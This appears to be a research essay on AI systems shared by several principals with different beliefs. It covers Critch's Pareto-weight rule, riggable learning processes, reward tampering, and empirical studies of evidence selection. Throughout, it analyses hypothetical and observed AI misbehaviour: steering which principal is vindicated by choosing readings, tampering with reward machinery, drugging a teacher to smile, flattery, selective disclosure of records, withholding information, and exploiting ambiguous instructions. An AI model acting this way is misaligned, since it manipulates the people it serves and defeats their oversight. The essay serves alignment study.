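If the mother says "banker", two worlds remain equally likely, one where the father agrees and one where he doesn't. The average of the objectives in these two worlds is exactly the banker's reward, as the rule requires. But in one of them, the supposedly true objective penalises success as a doctor, which neither parent suggested.

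For the chess player, the counterpart has to include worlds where the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the objectives alone and tails if it swaps them. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that some of the added environments may be impossible. Since behaviour is unchanged, the counterpart agent still swaps the objectives and throws the game. A process can therefore be formally uninfluenceable and still lead to bad behaviour, if its description includes worlds that nobody believes in.

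### Alice and Bob in place of the parents

If we replace the probabilities over reward functions with priority weights, the weighting rule is a learning process. Whether it is riggable depends on the forecast, as it did for the child.

Under the mixture forecast, the AI's objective is uninfluenceable. One proof uses the hidden coin $B$, which fits the definition directly because it determines whose utility function counts and the AI's actions cannot change it.

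There is another proof that manages without the coin. Treat each environment as a complete list of what every instrument would show under every action, and let $P^j(\mu)$ be the probability that principal $j$ gives to it. Then assign principal $j$ the share

$$s^j(\mu)=\frac{w^jP^j(\mu)}{\sum_k w^kP^k(\mu)}.$$

These shares depend only on the environment. If we average them over the environments that remain possible after a history, using the mixture forecast, the result is principal $j$'s usual updated weight. For the two instruments, with equal starting weights, the shares are:

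| What the instruments show | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Mixture forecast | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X red, Y red | 81% | 1% | 41% | 0.988 |
| X red, Y green | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0.5 |
| X green, Y red | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0.5 |
| X green, Y green | 1% | 81% | 41% | 0.012 |

Red on X leaves the top two rows, which now have probabilities of 82% and 18%. Averaging Alice's shares gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, the same weight as before. None of the shares is negative, and every environment in the table is one that Alice and Bob both consider possible.

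The table also shows why the own-forecast objective is riggable. The AI knows that X is red and Y is green, so it knows that it is in the second row, where Alice's share is one half. If the weights reflected everything the AI knew, they would stay at one half and it would gain nothing by reading X. But the weighting rule counts only the readings the AI has taken, so Alice's weight goes to 0.9 if the AI reads X and to 0.1 if it reads Y. The AI can therefore choose the weight by choosing what to read, like the child who knows what each parent will say and chooses which one to ask.

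The chess case has an equivalent here, again with made-up numbers. Suppose the own-forecast AI knows that one instrument shows red and the other green, but not which, and it has time to read only one. It also knows that if instrument X shows red, only Alice's job will be possible, and if instrument Y shows red, only Bob's will. Each job is worth 10 to its owner. Neither Alice nor Bob sees a connection between the instruments and the jobs.

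Whatever the AI reads, it expects Alice's final weight to average one half. But reading X gives 0.9 of the weight to whoever's job turns out to be possible, for a score of 9. Reading Y gives that person 0.1, for a score of 1, and reading nothing scores 5. The AI therefore reads X, and would do so even if each principal lost up to 4 as a result. In every case it does the job it would have done anyway.

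This doesn't contradict the guarantee for unriggable processes, which applies only when the worst result of one choice beats the best result of the other. Suppose reading X makes each principal worse off by 1. Alice gets 10 or 0 without the reading, depending on whose job is possible, and 9 or −1 with it. Reading always leaves her worse off, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out, because the worst result of not reading (0) is below the best result of reading (9). A designer who checked only that the average weights stayed constant would therefore miss this failure. The Pareto objective avoids it because the AI uses the principals' forecasts for everything, including the jobs. The AI scores reading at 4 and not reading at 5, so it declines to read.

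### Altering the mechanism

AI researchers often discuss a cruder kind of manipulation, in which an AI interferes with the machinery that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides this into tampering with the reward function and tampering with the information the function receives.

Their running example is an agent that moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. Visiting the user would correct this. Two squares on the grid control the rewards for rocks and diamonds, and the agent can flip either reward by standing on its square. The agent scores highest by setting both rewards to +1 and then collecting everything.

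In another version, the reward depends on what the agent sees. The agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and collect rewards for diamonds it never moved.

An AI working for Alice and Bob could do either of these things, but it can steer without doing them:

| What the AI does | Is the weighting rule intact? | Is the reading accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the stored weights in Alice's favour | No | It takes none |
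| Puts a red filter over instrument Y | Yes | No |
| Places an order to prove Alice right about a supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Reads X and leaves Y alone | Yes | Yes |

An inspector who checked the code and the instruments would catch the first two acts but find nothing wrong with the others. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward machinery would stop a sufficiently capable agent. Even if these defences worked, they wouldn't prevent steering, because the AI doesn't need to break into anything to steer.

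The boundary is less sharp than the table suggests. Everitt and colleagues count interference with the feedback that trains a reward function as tampering, and Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as similar to an incentive for such tampering. Under the tampering paper's definition, an agent tampers when it breaks one of the conditions under which its designers expected the reward function to be correct, and those conditions may never have been written down. If Alice and Bob assumed that the AI would choose its readings without regard to who would win, reading X breaks a condition and counts as tampering. If they agreed only on the formula, the AI has kept to the agreement. The AI gains the same 4 points either way, so the label matters more for assigning blame than for predicting behaviour.

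The two theories also describe observations differently. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* shows how to translate between them. In the tampering theory, the agent infers its reward function from some observations, called data, and applies that function to others, called states. Everitt and colleagues assume that the data do not directly affect the states or the rewards. A shared AI can't fully separate data from states. A late paper delivery counts against the principal who expected it on time, and it also leaves both principals without paper. The learning-process theory fits this problem better because it lets the agent infer its reward function from a history and apply the function to that same history.

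### A fact that nobody can look up

The proof that the Pareto objective is uninfluenceable relies on $B$, the hidden fact that Critch calls a fiction. Does the comparison with learning still hold if $B$ is a fiction?

It is partly the same, because a single learner has a similar difficulty. *Learning and manipulating learning* compares this difficulty to David Hume's point that facts about what is do not settle what ought to be. An AI cannot infer what a person prefers from observations alone, so a designer must supply an assumption that links the two. In the 2015 paper, a "moral fact" is a fact that the agent's programmers have made relevant to its values. Alice and Bob's agreement is also a link that somebody stipulated, so $B$ is not unusual in being made up.

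The two cases differ because the link a single learner draws between evidence and its objective can be wrong about someone. If the child becomes a banker and hates it, the learning process has missed something about the child. The AI that works for Alice and Bob already knows what each of them wants, and no further investigation could show that Bob's wishes were the wrong ones. A weight of 0.9 for Alice reflects how the bet between her and Bob stands. When the AI steers, it is therefore rigging that bet rather than making a mistake about what either of them wants, and Bob can complain that he lost influence in a way he never agreed to risk.

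The difference also affects how we should judge what the AI does to get evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with an uninfluenceable process may still go to harmful lengths to learn its objective, for instance by forcefully interrogating its user. If the user has real preferences, what the agent learns at least helps it serve the user. The cake robot will let each principal lose up to 7 to see the cake's colour, which its objective treats as evidence about a coin toss that never happened. Alice and Bob both accept that loss in advance, but people outside the agreement have not accepted theirs, which appear in neither utility function.

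Critch adds that if a person's mind worked roughly this way, updating toward one set of values might feel like "finding an answer" to a moral question. People could misread a machine's output in the same way. If a screen showed a shared AI's weights as its confidence that each principal's values were correct, Alice's values would look better and better supported as the buses kept running late.

The proof also assumes that Alice and Bob each have a settled utility function at the start. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, defines an uninfluenceable process as one whose result depends only on the initial state of the world. Its readers disagreed about whether human values could be part of that state. One reader argued that people build their deepest values over time, through reflection, so a machine can't learn them as though they were a historical fact. Another replied that the values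 are already implicit in whatever the brain is computing, and asked why anyone should care where a long process of reflection ends up unless they already valued it. The first reader conceded that everyday wants, such as having a nice time, might well exist from the start, but thought that views about the long-run future of the universe probably don't.

An AI that helps shape what its principals come to want can make them easier to satisfy without changing the weights, and a constant average weight does not prevent this. The problem hardly matters for a laundry robot, but it might matter a great deal for an AI shared by two governments, a case Critch also had in mind.

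### The smiling teacher

The sharpest criticism of the theory is an example in the comments on *Learning and manipulating learning*. In the example, a reward function counts how much an AI's human teacher smiles, and the learning process gives this reward function a probability of 1 whatever happens. The AI can't influence what it learns, because there is nothing to learn, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter argued that a property called uninfluenceability ought to rule out such behaviour, and concluded that this line of mathematics was most likely a dead end.

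The example is correct, and it shows that the name "uninfluenceability" is too broad. The property concerns how an agent comes to have an objective. The drug is a way of pursuing an objective the agent already has, and any agent built to count smiles would have the same reason to use it, whether or not it learnt anything. This seriously limits what the property can do for safety, but it is a weak reason to drop the property, since a riggable process adds a second problem to a bad objective. The commenter also accepted that the property might still be worth having.

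The same limit applies to Alice and Bob. Suppose the AI's record of Bob's utility function counts how often he says he is satisfied. The AI may then do well under the Pareto objective by flattering Bob or keeping bad news from him. The same would be true under fixed weights, so removing the incentive to steer does not remove this incentive.

The commenter's other worry is more relevant to shared AI. If an agent can clearly influence what it learns, a forecast that rules this out probably contains some strange assumptions, which could make the agent's behaviour unsafe or wasteful. The Pareto objective has this feature. Even if the AI has records showing that X is red and Y is green, it plans with the mixture forecast and has no reason to prefer one reading to the other. Its choice still determines who wins, although it gains nothing from this, and something else has to break the tie, perhaps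 the order in which an engineer listed the instruments.

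## Should the AI plan with its principals' beliefs or its own?

Suppose the laundry robot has studied a barometer for years and now puts the chance of a dry afternoon at 20%. Alice still thinks it is 80%, Bob thinks it is 50%, and neither believes the barometer has anything to do with the weather. As before, both value the garden at 10 if the afternoon is dry and 0 if it rains, and indoors at 6. With equal weights, the Pareto objective gives the garden 6.5 (the average of 8 and 5) and indoors 6, so the robot hangs the washing outside. By the robot's own forecast, the garden is worth only 2 to each of them, while indoors is worth 6.

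The Pareto objective takes the barometer reading into account only through each principal's view of what it means, and Alice and Bob think it means nothing. The robot therefore can't use its own, better understanding of the evidence, even though Alice and Bob want exactly the same thing.

### Three designs compared

A designer could keep the washing dry by letting the AI plan with its own forecast. The principals' weights could still depend on how well each principal predicts, which gives the own-forecast objective, or they could stay fixed. In the table, a design passes the test at signing if no other policy looks better to both principals at that time.

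| Design | Does it pass the test at signing? | Does it use the AI's better knowledge? | Does it avoid steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto objective | Yes | No: it hangs the washing in the rain | Yes, if the AI applies it exactly |
| Own-forecast objective | Not always: it makes the cake bet, but it also reads instrument X at a loss to both | Yes, but partly in order to steer | No |
| Fixed-weight objective with the AI's forecast | No: it shares the cake, for 20 each instead of 27 | Yes | Yes |

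The own-forecast objective is the worst option. It settles bets as the Pareto objective does but plans with the best forecast available, and this combination causes steering. It also gives up the guarantee at signing, and a designer willing to do that could avoid steering entirely by fixing the weights.

### Can one design pass all three tests?

If the AI's forecast differs from the mixture forecast, no design can plan with the AI's forecast and still pass the test at signing in every task. Only a policy that maximises the Pareto objective passes that test, and the AI's forecast doesn't appear in the objective. Once the principals have settled their starting weights, the AI can use its own forecast only to choose between policies with equal scores.

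Any difference between the AI's forecast and the mixture of its principals' forecasts changes the best choice in some task. When Alice and Bob want the same thing, the Pareto objective amounts to planning with the mixture forecast, which gives a dry afternoon a 65% chance. An AI whose own forecast is 62% would also choose the garden, because the garden is the better choice above 60%. But if drying indoors were worth 6.3 instead of 6, the AI would choose indoors if it planned with its own forecast, and the garden if it used the mixture.

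A designer might let the AI use its knowledge only to break ties. Suppose the robot can read instrument X or Y, but not both, before dividing the cake. Either reading would settle the same bet, so their scores tie, but the robot knows as before that X will show red and Y will show green. If a whole cake is worth 31 to Alice and 30 to Bob, a robot that breaks the tie with its own forecast reads X every time, and Alice gets the cake. This is steering again, although neither principal would have objected beforehand to reading X.

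The designer could let the AI use its own beliefs only to break ties that have no bearing on the weights, such as a choice between two otherwise equally good shops when the AI knows that one is closed. That would pass all three tests, but exact ties are rare, and the robot would still hang the washing in the rain.

A better way to resolve the conflict between the tests is to require less of the policy at signing. Alice and Bob only need a policy that each prefers to having no shared robot. If they would otherwise toss a coin for the cake, with an expected value of 15 to each, both should accept a fixed-weight robot that shares it. If each could get 22 by buying their own robot, sharing would not be enough, but the bet would. So the conflict is most serious when the principals have good alternatives.

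### What persuades people to share an AI

The case for using the principals' beliefs starts from Critch and Russell's argument that people will adopt shared systems only if sharing is more attractive than owning separate ones. Their examples include office software that a team controls jointly, domestic robots for a family, and a security system for several companies or nations. Critch adds that if the parties won't share a system, it is pointless to ask whose values it should serve.

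The principals may also dispute that the AI's knowledge is better. Alice believes that a robot that follows the barometer will keep the washing indoors on fine days, at an expected loss of 2 each time. The manufacturer's confidence alone gives her no reason to agree to that.

This is an argument about what people will accept. It doesn't show that the policy will turn out well for them, and in the cake example there is good reason to think that it won't. Let $q$ be any single probability that the cake is red. The bet is then worth $30q$ to Alice and $30(1-q)$ to Bob, so the average is

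$$\frac{30q+30(1-q)}{2}=15,$$

whatever $q$ is. Sharing is worth 20 to each. Alice herself would agree that the bet lowers the average, because she expects 27 for herself and only 3 for Bob. She signs because she thinks that the loss will be his, and Bob signs because he thinks that it will be hers.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a poor country with old traditions whose people all want a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Half of them expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life disappears, and they look forward to that. The other half love the old way of life and expect the bridge only to add a little convenience. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree. Mongin argues that the organisation should give their agreement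 no weight.

Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons to rank one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The observer can look only to the reasons behind people's preferences, and in this case those contradict each other. He concludes that the agreement leaves open whether the organisation should build the bridge, not that it should refuse to.

Mongin's formal example has the same structure as a choice between two ways of betting on the cake. Alice and Bob both prefer "red to Alice, green to Bob" to the reverse, by 27 to 3, because they disagree both about which colour is likelier and about who should have the cake. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, such a case exists whenever two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and their probabilities differ at all, because the theory allows events to be divided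 finely enough to find a sharp disagreement. A robot with a long series of gauge readings can find a sharp disagreement between Alice and Bob in much the same way.

Mongin distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide. He allows that a unanimous decision by citizens has a democratic authority that a shared preference lacks, and he doubts that spurious unanimity is enough to overturn such a decision. Alice and Bob made a decision when they signed their agreement, so his argument bears more on a designer who recommends the bet because both of them would like it than on an AI that settles a bet they knowingly made.

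### Two ways to discount a bet

Economists have proposed narrower standards that exclude this kind of agreement. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) keeps the usual requirement that everyone affected prefers the change given their own beliefs, and adds that there must be some single belief under which they would all prefer it.

In one example, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two thirds and Bill at one third. No shared probability could make both of them want the bet, so it fails the test. In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company and Barry has the million dollars it needs. Agnes thinks the company has a 90% chance of success and Barry thinks it has a 30% chance, but both would want the deal even if they agreed on 90%. The deal passes the test because its purpose is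 to share a risk.

The cake bet fails because Alice would need $q$ to be above two thirds and Bob would need it to be below one third. Buying a reliable weather forecast for the laundry passes, because Alice and Bob would both gain from it if they agreed that a dry afternoon was 50% likely. The standard therefore separates observations that improve a decision from observations that only settle a bet. The search for a shared belief doesn't use any information about what Alice and Bob believe, so they can't influence that part by misreporting their beliefs.

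But the shared belief can be one that nobody holds, which leaves a loophole. Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which two investors are certain of different outcomes, and their joint venture passes only because both would profit in a third outcome that neither expects. A designer could get the cake bet through in the same way, by adding to the policy that if the cake is blue, Alice and Bob will share it and the robot will do each of them a small favour. Anyone certain of a blue cake would think this better for both than plain sharing, so the whole policy, including the bet, would pass.

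Gilboa and colleagues accept such cases because when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and perhaps all are. Gilboa and Samuelson later suggest, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, that the earlier definition may be too narrow for people who don't reason with precise probabilities.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) considers only beliefs that lie between those of the people involved. Its main example is a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow's filling was natural. Joe was 90% sure that it was, and Bob was 90% sure that it wasn't. The loser would pay the winner $100. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would then spend $50 on a new one. Each expected to gain $35, although together they were certain to lose $50. The cake robot makes the same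 kind of deal when it lets both principals lose something to see the colour.

Their *belief-neutral* criterion ranks one option below another if its total value is lower under every belief in the range. If Alice and Bob count equally, sharing the cake ranks above the bet, because sharing yields 40 in total and the bet yields 30 for any probability of red from 10% to 90%. Another version of the criterion doesn't require weighting people against each other. An option is inefficient in this version if, under each belief in the range, some alternative would be better for one person and worse for nobody. The cake bet is also inefficient by this definition. If the probability of red is 90%, for instance, the bet gives Alice 27 and Bob 3. A lottery with a 70% chance of giving Alice everything and a 30% chance of sharing would give her the same 27 and Bob 6.

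The two standards lead to different advice about the bet. The no-betting standard doesn't rank the bet above sharing, but it doesn't rank sharing above the bet either, because both principals prefer the bet. The belief-neutral criterion favours sharing, so an AI that followed it would refuse a bet that both of its principals had requested.

Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is paternalistic. They limit it to cases where the planner knows that some of the beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and exclude cases where people just start from different probabilities. Critch's theorem is about people who still disagree after discussing their disagreement, so the criterion applies to them only if we regard that kind of disagreement as a mistake.

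The criterion can also leave options unranked. If Bob thought the pillow was poisonous and that removing it would bring a $100 benefit, the bet would create value under his belief and destroy it under Joe's. Brunnermeier and colleagues would then leave the bettors alone.

Neither standard ensures that the washing stays dry. Alice prefers the garden and Bob prefers indoors, so the no-betting standard has no agreement to examine. The belief-neutral criterion considers probabilities from 50% to 80%, and the better place to dry the washing changes at 60%, so it doesn't settle the choice. The robot's own 20% is outside that range. Brunnermeier and colleagues would let a planner with good evidence widen the range, but other weakened versions of the Pareto rule are stricter. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes a result by Danan, Gajdos and colleagues in which a rule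 designed to avoid spurious unanimity still keeps the planner's beliefs within the range of the individuals' beliefs. An AI can use these standards to decide when to distrust a bet, but most of them give it little permission to act on what it alone knows.

### Signing up on false beliefs

Critch shares some of these doubts about his own theorem. In December 2020, he told Filan that he wasn't recommending it and that many bad outcomes result from the process it describes. In his example, he agrees to record the podcast interview because he assumes that the recording software respects his privacy, while Filan knows that the company behind it is terrible. Critch is later harmed because he acted on a false belief, and a shared AI would repeat that bet at every time step.

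When Filan asked how the paper might make the world worse, Critch imagined someone taking the formula and just running it. Everyone would be excited to join because the arrangement would look great by their own beliefs, and those whose beliefs were wrong would end up "really screwed over". He thought this unlikely, but he had no theorem for balancing the need to bring people together against the need to treat them fairly.

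The software example doesn't quite fit the theorem, which assumes that each party knows what the other believes. If Critch had known Filan's opinion of the company, he would probably have asked about it before agreeing. But the worry also applies when the parties know each other's beliefs. If Bob's forecasts of the buses are worse than Alice's, his share of the weight can fall from half to 4% in twenty days, even if he knew her forecasts from the start.

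Filan suggested that people already live with institutions that reward better predictions, such as the stock market. Critch doubted that everyone accepts these institutions, citing the Occupy Wall Street protests. He worried about a small group that can afford the best predictions and uses its gains to increase its advantage. Filan replied that someone who knows little about individual companies can buy an index fund. The nearest equivalent for Bob is to report Alice's probabilities as his own. No observation could then change the weights, but the AI would also use her beliefs to decide what was good for him.

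### Telling the principals what the AI knows

An AI with a better forecast could share it with its principals. If Alice and Bob trust the robot's record, they can treat its forecast as one more observation. When it reports 20%, both revise their estimates to 20%, and the robot, following the Pareto objective, keeps the washing indoors. This design passes all three tests in the laundry example because the mixture forecast now matches the AI's.

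Critch told Filan that this possibility is missing from the paper. He thinks an AI should mostly leave people's preferences alone, but people can improve one another's beliefs by sharing information. He hopes researchers will design ways for the institutions that govern a powerful AI to share information this way.

Passing on what the principals already know can help too. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose that 1% of the balls are white and both people happen to draw one. Each thinks that the other probably drew black, and so gives "even" a probability of 1%. An AI that only averaged their forecasts would get a mixture forecast of 1% as well, but an observer who hears both answers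 can work out that both balls were white, so "even" is certain. If the observer tells each person the other's answer, they can work it out too.

Alice and Bob must trust the AI strongly for its announcement to remove a disagreement as wide as theirs about the cake. Suppose the AI announces that the cake is red. If they think its announcements are right 90% of the time, Bob's probability of red rises from 10% to only 50%. If they think its announcements are right 99% of the time, Bob's probability rises to 92% and Alice's to more than 99%.

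The timing of the announcement also matters. If the AI speaks before Alice and Bob sign, and they trust it at 99%, they have little left to bet on. With equal weights, the robot will split the cake between them unless the cake turns out to be the other colour. If the AI speaks after they have signed, the announcement counts as an observation, which Alice predicted better than Bob. Her weight rises to 0.89, and she gets the whole cake unless the AI is mistaken.

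Given their prior beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect 27 if the AI stays quiet until they have signed and about 20 if it speaks first, so both would ask it to stay quiet. Suppose the AI already works for them under the Pareto objective and can choose whether to brief them before they make an agreement about the cake. It then scores about 7 more by saying nothing, because this preserves a disagreement that it could have resolved. The silence is no easier to justify than the bet itself, since Alice and Bob would not both want it if they shared a belief about the colour, whatever that belief was.

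An AI that plans with its own forecast, and only wants its principals to share its view, has reason to be open with them. It will usually expect more information to bring them closer to that view, as Kartik, Lee and Suen show in *Information Validates the Prior* (2020). *Slow persuasion* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about a sender who releases information over time. If the sender and receiver differ only in their beliefs, and information is valuable, a sufficiently patient sender reveals everything. The laundry robot would be in this position if Alice and Bob could overrule it.

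By contrast, an own-forecast AI that wants Alice ahead of Bob has interests that conflict with Bob's. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example in which the sender and receiver want different things and full disclosure reduces the sender's payoff from about 0.71 to zero. Suppose the AI has ten bus records, five late and five on time, and Alice and Bob calculate the weights from whatever it shows them. Showing all ten leaves the weights equal, so serving Alice on a job worth 10 scores 5. Showing only the five late ones gives Alice 88% of the weight and raises the score to 8.8, even though every record shown is genuine. Critch's formula prevents this when the AI applies it exactly, because the formula counts everything the AI has observed, whether or not anyone else has seen it.

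Principals who know that the AI holds ten records can also draw conclusions from the missing five. Kartik and colleagues study a similar inference in a market where sellers know something about their own quality and can pay for a public test. Buyers think less of a seller who declines. But fewer sellers choose to take the test when it is more informative, so Alice and Bob can't rely on an AI to volunteer for the most revealing checks. An independent source of information helps more. In a related model by Kartik and colleagues, senders can pay to make themselves look better than they are. Better outside information makes this less worthwhile, because the sender expects it to correct more of the false impression.

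## Has any AI system been seen to do this?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI will steer which principal's beliefs are vindicated when its principals disagree about the facts. There are two small simulations, one of an agent whose priorities shift and one of an agent that chooses what to learn. More recent studies have found language models selecting evidence to suit a belief or choosing questions to suit a sponsor, but in most cases a prompt had supplied the belief or told the model to favour the sponsor.

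### Shifting weights on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues used FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid by moving north, south, east or west. One principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move works. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery enough that 20% of moves take the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose. The agent always knows where it is, so all it can learn is whether the ice is slippery.

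In the first run, the ice was firm. The agent headed for goal 2, in the top right-hand corner, but after eight successful moves it turned downwards, towards goal 1. The first principal had given those eight successes a probability of 1, and the second had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first principal's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's. If the two had started with equal weights, the first would now have had 86% of the total.

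In the second run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had thought slipping was impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how well the second principal, who lost out, would have expected to do at each point in the first run. From each position, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times using that principal's beliefs. The principal would have expected to do well until the agent turned, and much worse right after.

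The weights moved as the theorem requires, but the agent had almost no opportunity to steer. A successful move in any direction multiplies the ratio by 1.25, except perhaps at the edge of the grid. The agent could therefore gather more evidence for one principal only by making more moves, which an own-forecast agent that knew the ice was firm might have done by pacing back and forth. But this agent planned with the mixture forecast, under which pacing raises no principal's expected weight.

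The conference reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues had other complaints. One wanted more experiments, including some in which the agent could not see everything. Another noted that the grid had very few squares and that the agent used models supplied in advance, so it did not learn by trial and error.

### A robot that asks its parents

Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent a choice of what to observe. They modelled the example of a child who asks its parents about a career as a robot on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one step north of the robot's starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the robot reaches determines which reward counts. Until then, each reward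 counts for half.

The robot learnt by trial and error which moves scored best, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. They compared the robot with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward is the one the mother would name if asked. They also treated her answer as correct when judging the robot.

| What the parents say | What the robot learns to do | Robot's score by its own count | Robot's score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
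|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same as each other, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

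In the first row, where the process is riggable, the robot makes four extra moves to get an answer that is always the same. Going straight to the money would have left it 0.4 better off under either reward. The AI that gives something up to read instrument X makes the same mistake.

The second row resembles refusing to read instrument Y. If the robot asks its father, the doctor's reward will count in full, and the robot will get 0.7 from the stethoscope after three moves. If it asks nobody, the banker's reward still counts for half, so the robot collects half of 10.

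The robot in the third row asks its father because he is nearer, not to push towards banking, since either parent is equally likely to say "banker". When the parents disagree, which is half the time, it fetches the wrong thing and gets −0.3. The process is unriggable but still influenceable, and the robot gets less than half the reward it could have had.

The first two rows come closest to an observed case of steering. Nobody told the robot to make the pointless trip or to avoid its parents. But the researchers wrote the scoring rule to study this incentive, and any competent learner should find the best policy on such a small grid. The parents also aren't principals, since they have no forecasts to vindicate, and a single answer shifts all the weight.

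### Choosing the question

A language model can influence a decision by choosing which question to ask, even if everyone else is honest. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), GPT-6 Sol asked a simulated shopper one question comparing two features of a product, such as comfort and battery life. The shopper answered truthfully. A separate instance of the model, which was not told that either of the two products had a sponsor, then made a recommendation.

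After a neutral question, the system recommended the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases. When the prompt told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, that rose to 28. Judged by the shoppers' assigned preferences, the outcome was worse than with the neutral question in 12 of the 40 cases and better in none.

This is close to what happens with instrument X. The answer is true and the recommender responds to it sensibly, just as the weighting rule responds correctly to a genuine red reading. But the questioner was following instructions. When Li told it only that the platform would benefit from a sale and that it should remain helpful, it asked about both products' strengths in 39 of the 40 cases, and no recommendation changed. The test also had only one shopper at a time, so the questioner could not favour one shopper over another, and every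 product category used the same basic template.

### Looking for evidence that fits a belief

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, stating a belief in an agent's prompt was enough to change which evidence the agent found. Each prompt contained a short paragraph expressing an opinion, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but no request for a particular result. The agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then chose one of the hundred models to report.

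Agents with opposite opinions about immigration reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.028 for human research teams with opposite opinions working on the same data. The agents' results were almost identical in the first round but diverged as they decided what to try next, and the gap widened further when they chose which result to report. Scrambling the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare reduced the gap to 0.008 but did not eliminate it.

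For example, two agents found a small negative effect using nearly the same simple method. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt treated it as a finding. The other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and planned another analysis to control for them. Either response is defensible, as is either stopping or continuing with a gauge when one principal is ahead.

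However, these agents were not scored on whether their beliefs proved right. They may just have been playing the part of a researcher with strong opinions. Each agent also had only one belief, and nobody's share of anything depended on the result.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) used a blunter prompt but found much smaller shifts in the estimates. The prompt told two coding agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best matched a hypothesis. Over 20 runs, the share of clearly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The first agent still reversed its verdict on the hypothesis.

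Which of these happens matters a good deal for a shared AI. If a formula calculates the weights from a log of readings, the AI can't skew them by slanting its verdict, but it can by slanting its choice of readings, and the log will still look genuine.

### Declining to look

An AI can also steer by avoiding evidence. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models whether to launch a system, such as a fraud detector, and let them inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch scored 100, a failure after launch scored −150 and cancelling scored 0. In a follow-up on 50 scenarios, all four always inspected when doing so lost them no points and had no further consequences. Deducting 60 points for inspecting cut the rate to 18% for OpenAI's o3, about a third for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 72% for Claude Opus 4.8.

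In the condition most like avoiding instrument Y, inspection was free but created a duty to deal with any problem, which might delay or cancel the launch. o3 inspected only 40% of the time. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 inspected 86% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 always inspected, even with the threat.

Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly avoiding costs and threats to the payoff, with little sign that they preferred not to know. That seems right, but an own-forecast AI also avoids readings to protect its score. In Tafveez's test, the act of inspecting could itself cause a loss by ending the project, whereas a free reading of Y only moves weight to Bob.

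The models' own explanations can't answer this question. Tafveez gave the models' reasons for skipping an inspection to another model, which classified none of them as deliberate ignorance. But in a set of cases where models had skipped the inspection, describing the evidence as a named report changed between 48% and 80% of the decisions. Only 20% to 68% of the models' new explanations mentioned this change.

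### Choosing what the request means

A model can make its job easier by choosing a convenient meaning for an instruction. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to comply with the user while keeping as many of their own possessions as they could. The user then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it always said more than one.

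Choi and colleagues also gave models an ambiguous scoring rule in a card game, then ran each case again with the payouts swapped. A model that always interpreted the rule the same way would average 50 on their scale. The more capable models scored above 50 because they tended to change their interpretation to suit the payout, though even the highest scorer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far from consistent in doing this.

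These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their prompts gave them the competing goal. Llama also handed over one item whether it had 10 or 10,000, and regardless of what the items were worth, which looks more like a fixed response than a calculation. A model can know what someone meant and still act on another interpretation that better serves its assigned goal, and this is the finding that carries over to steering.

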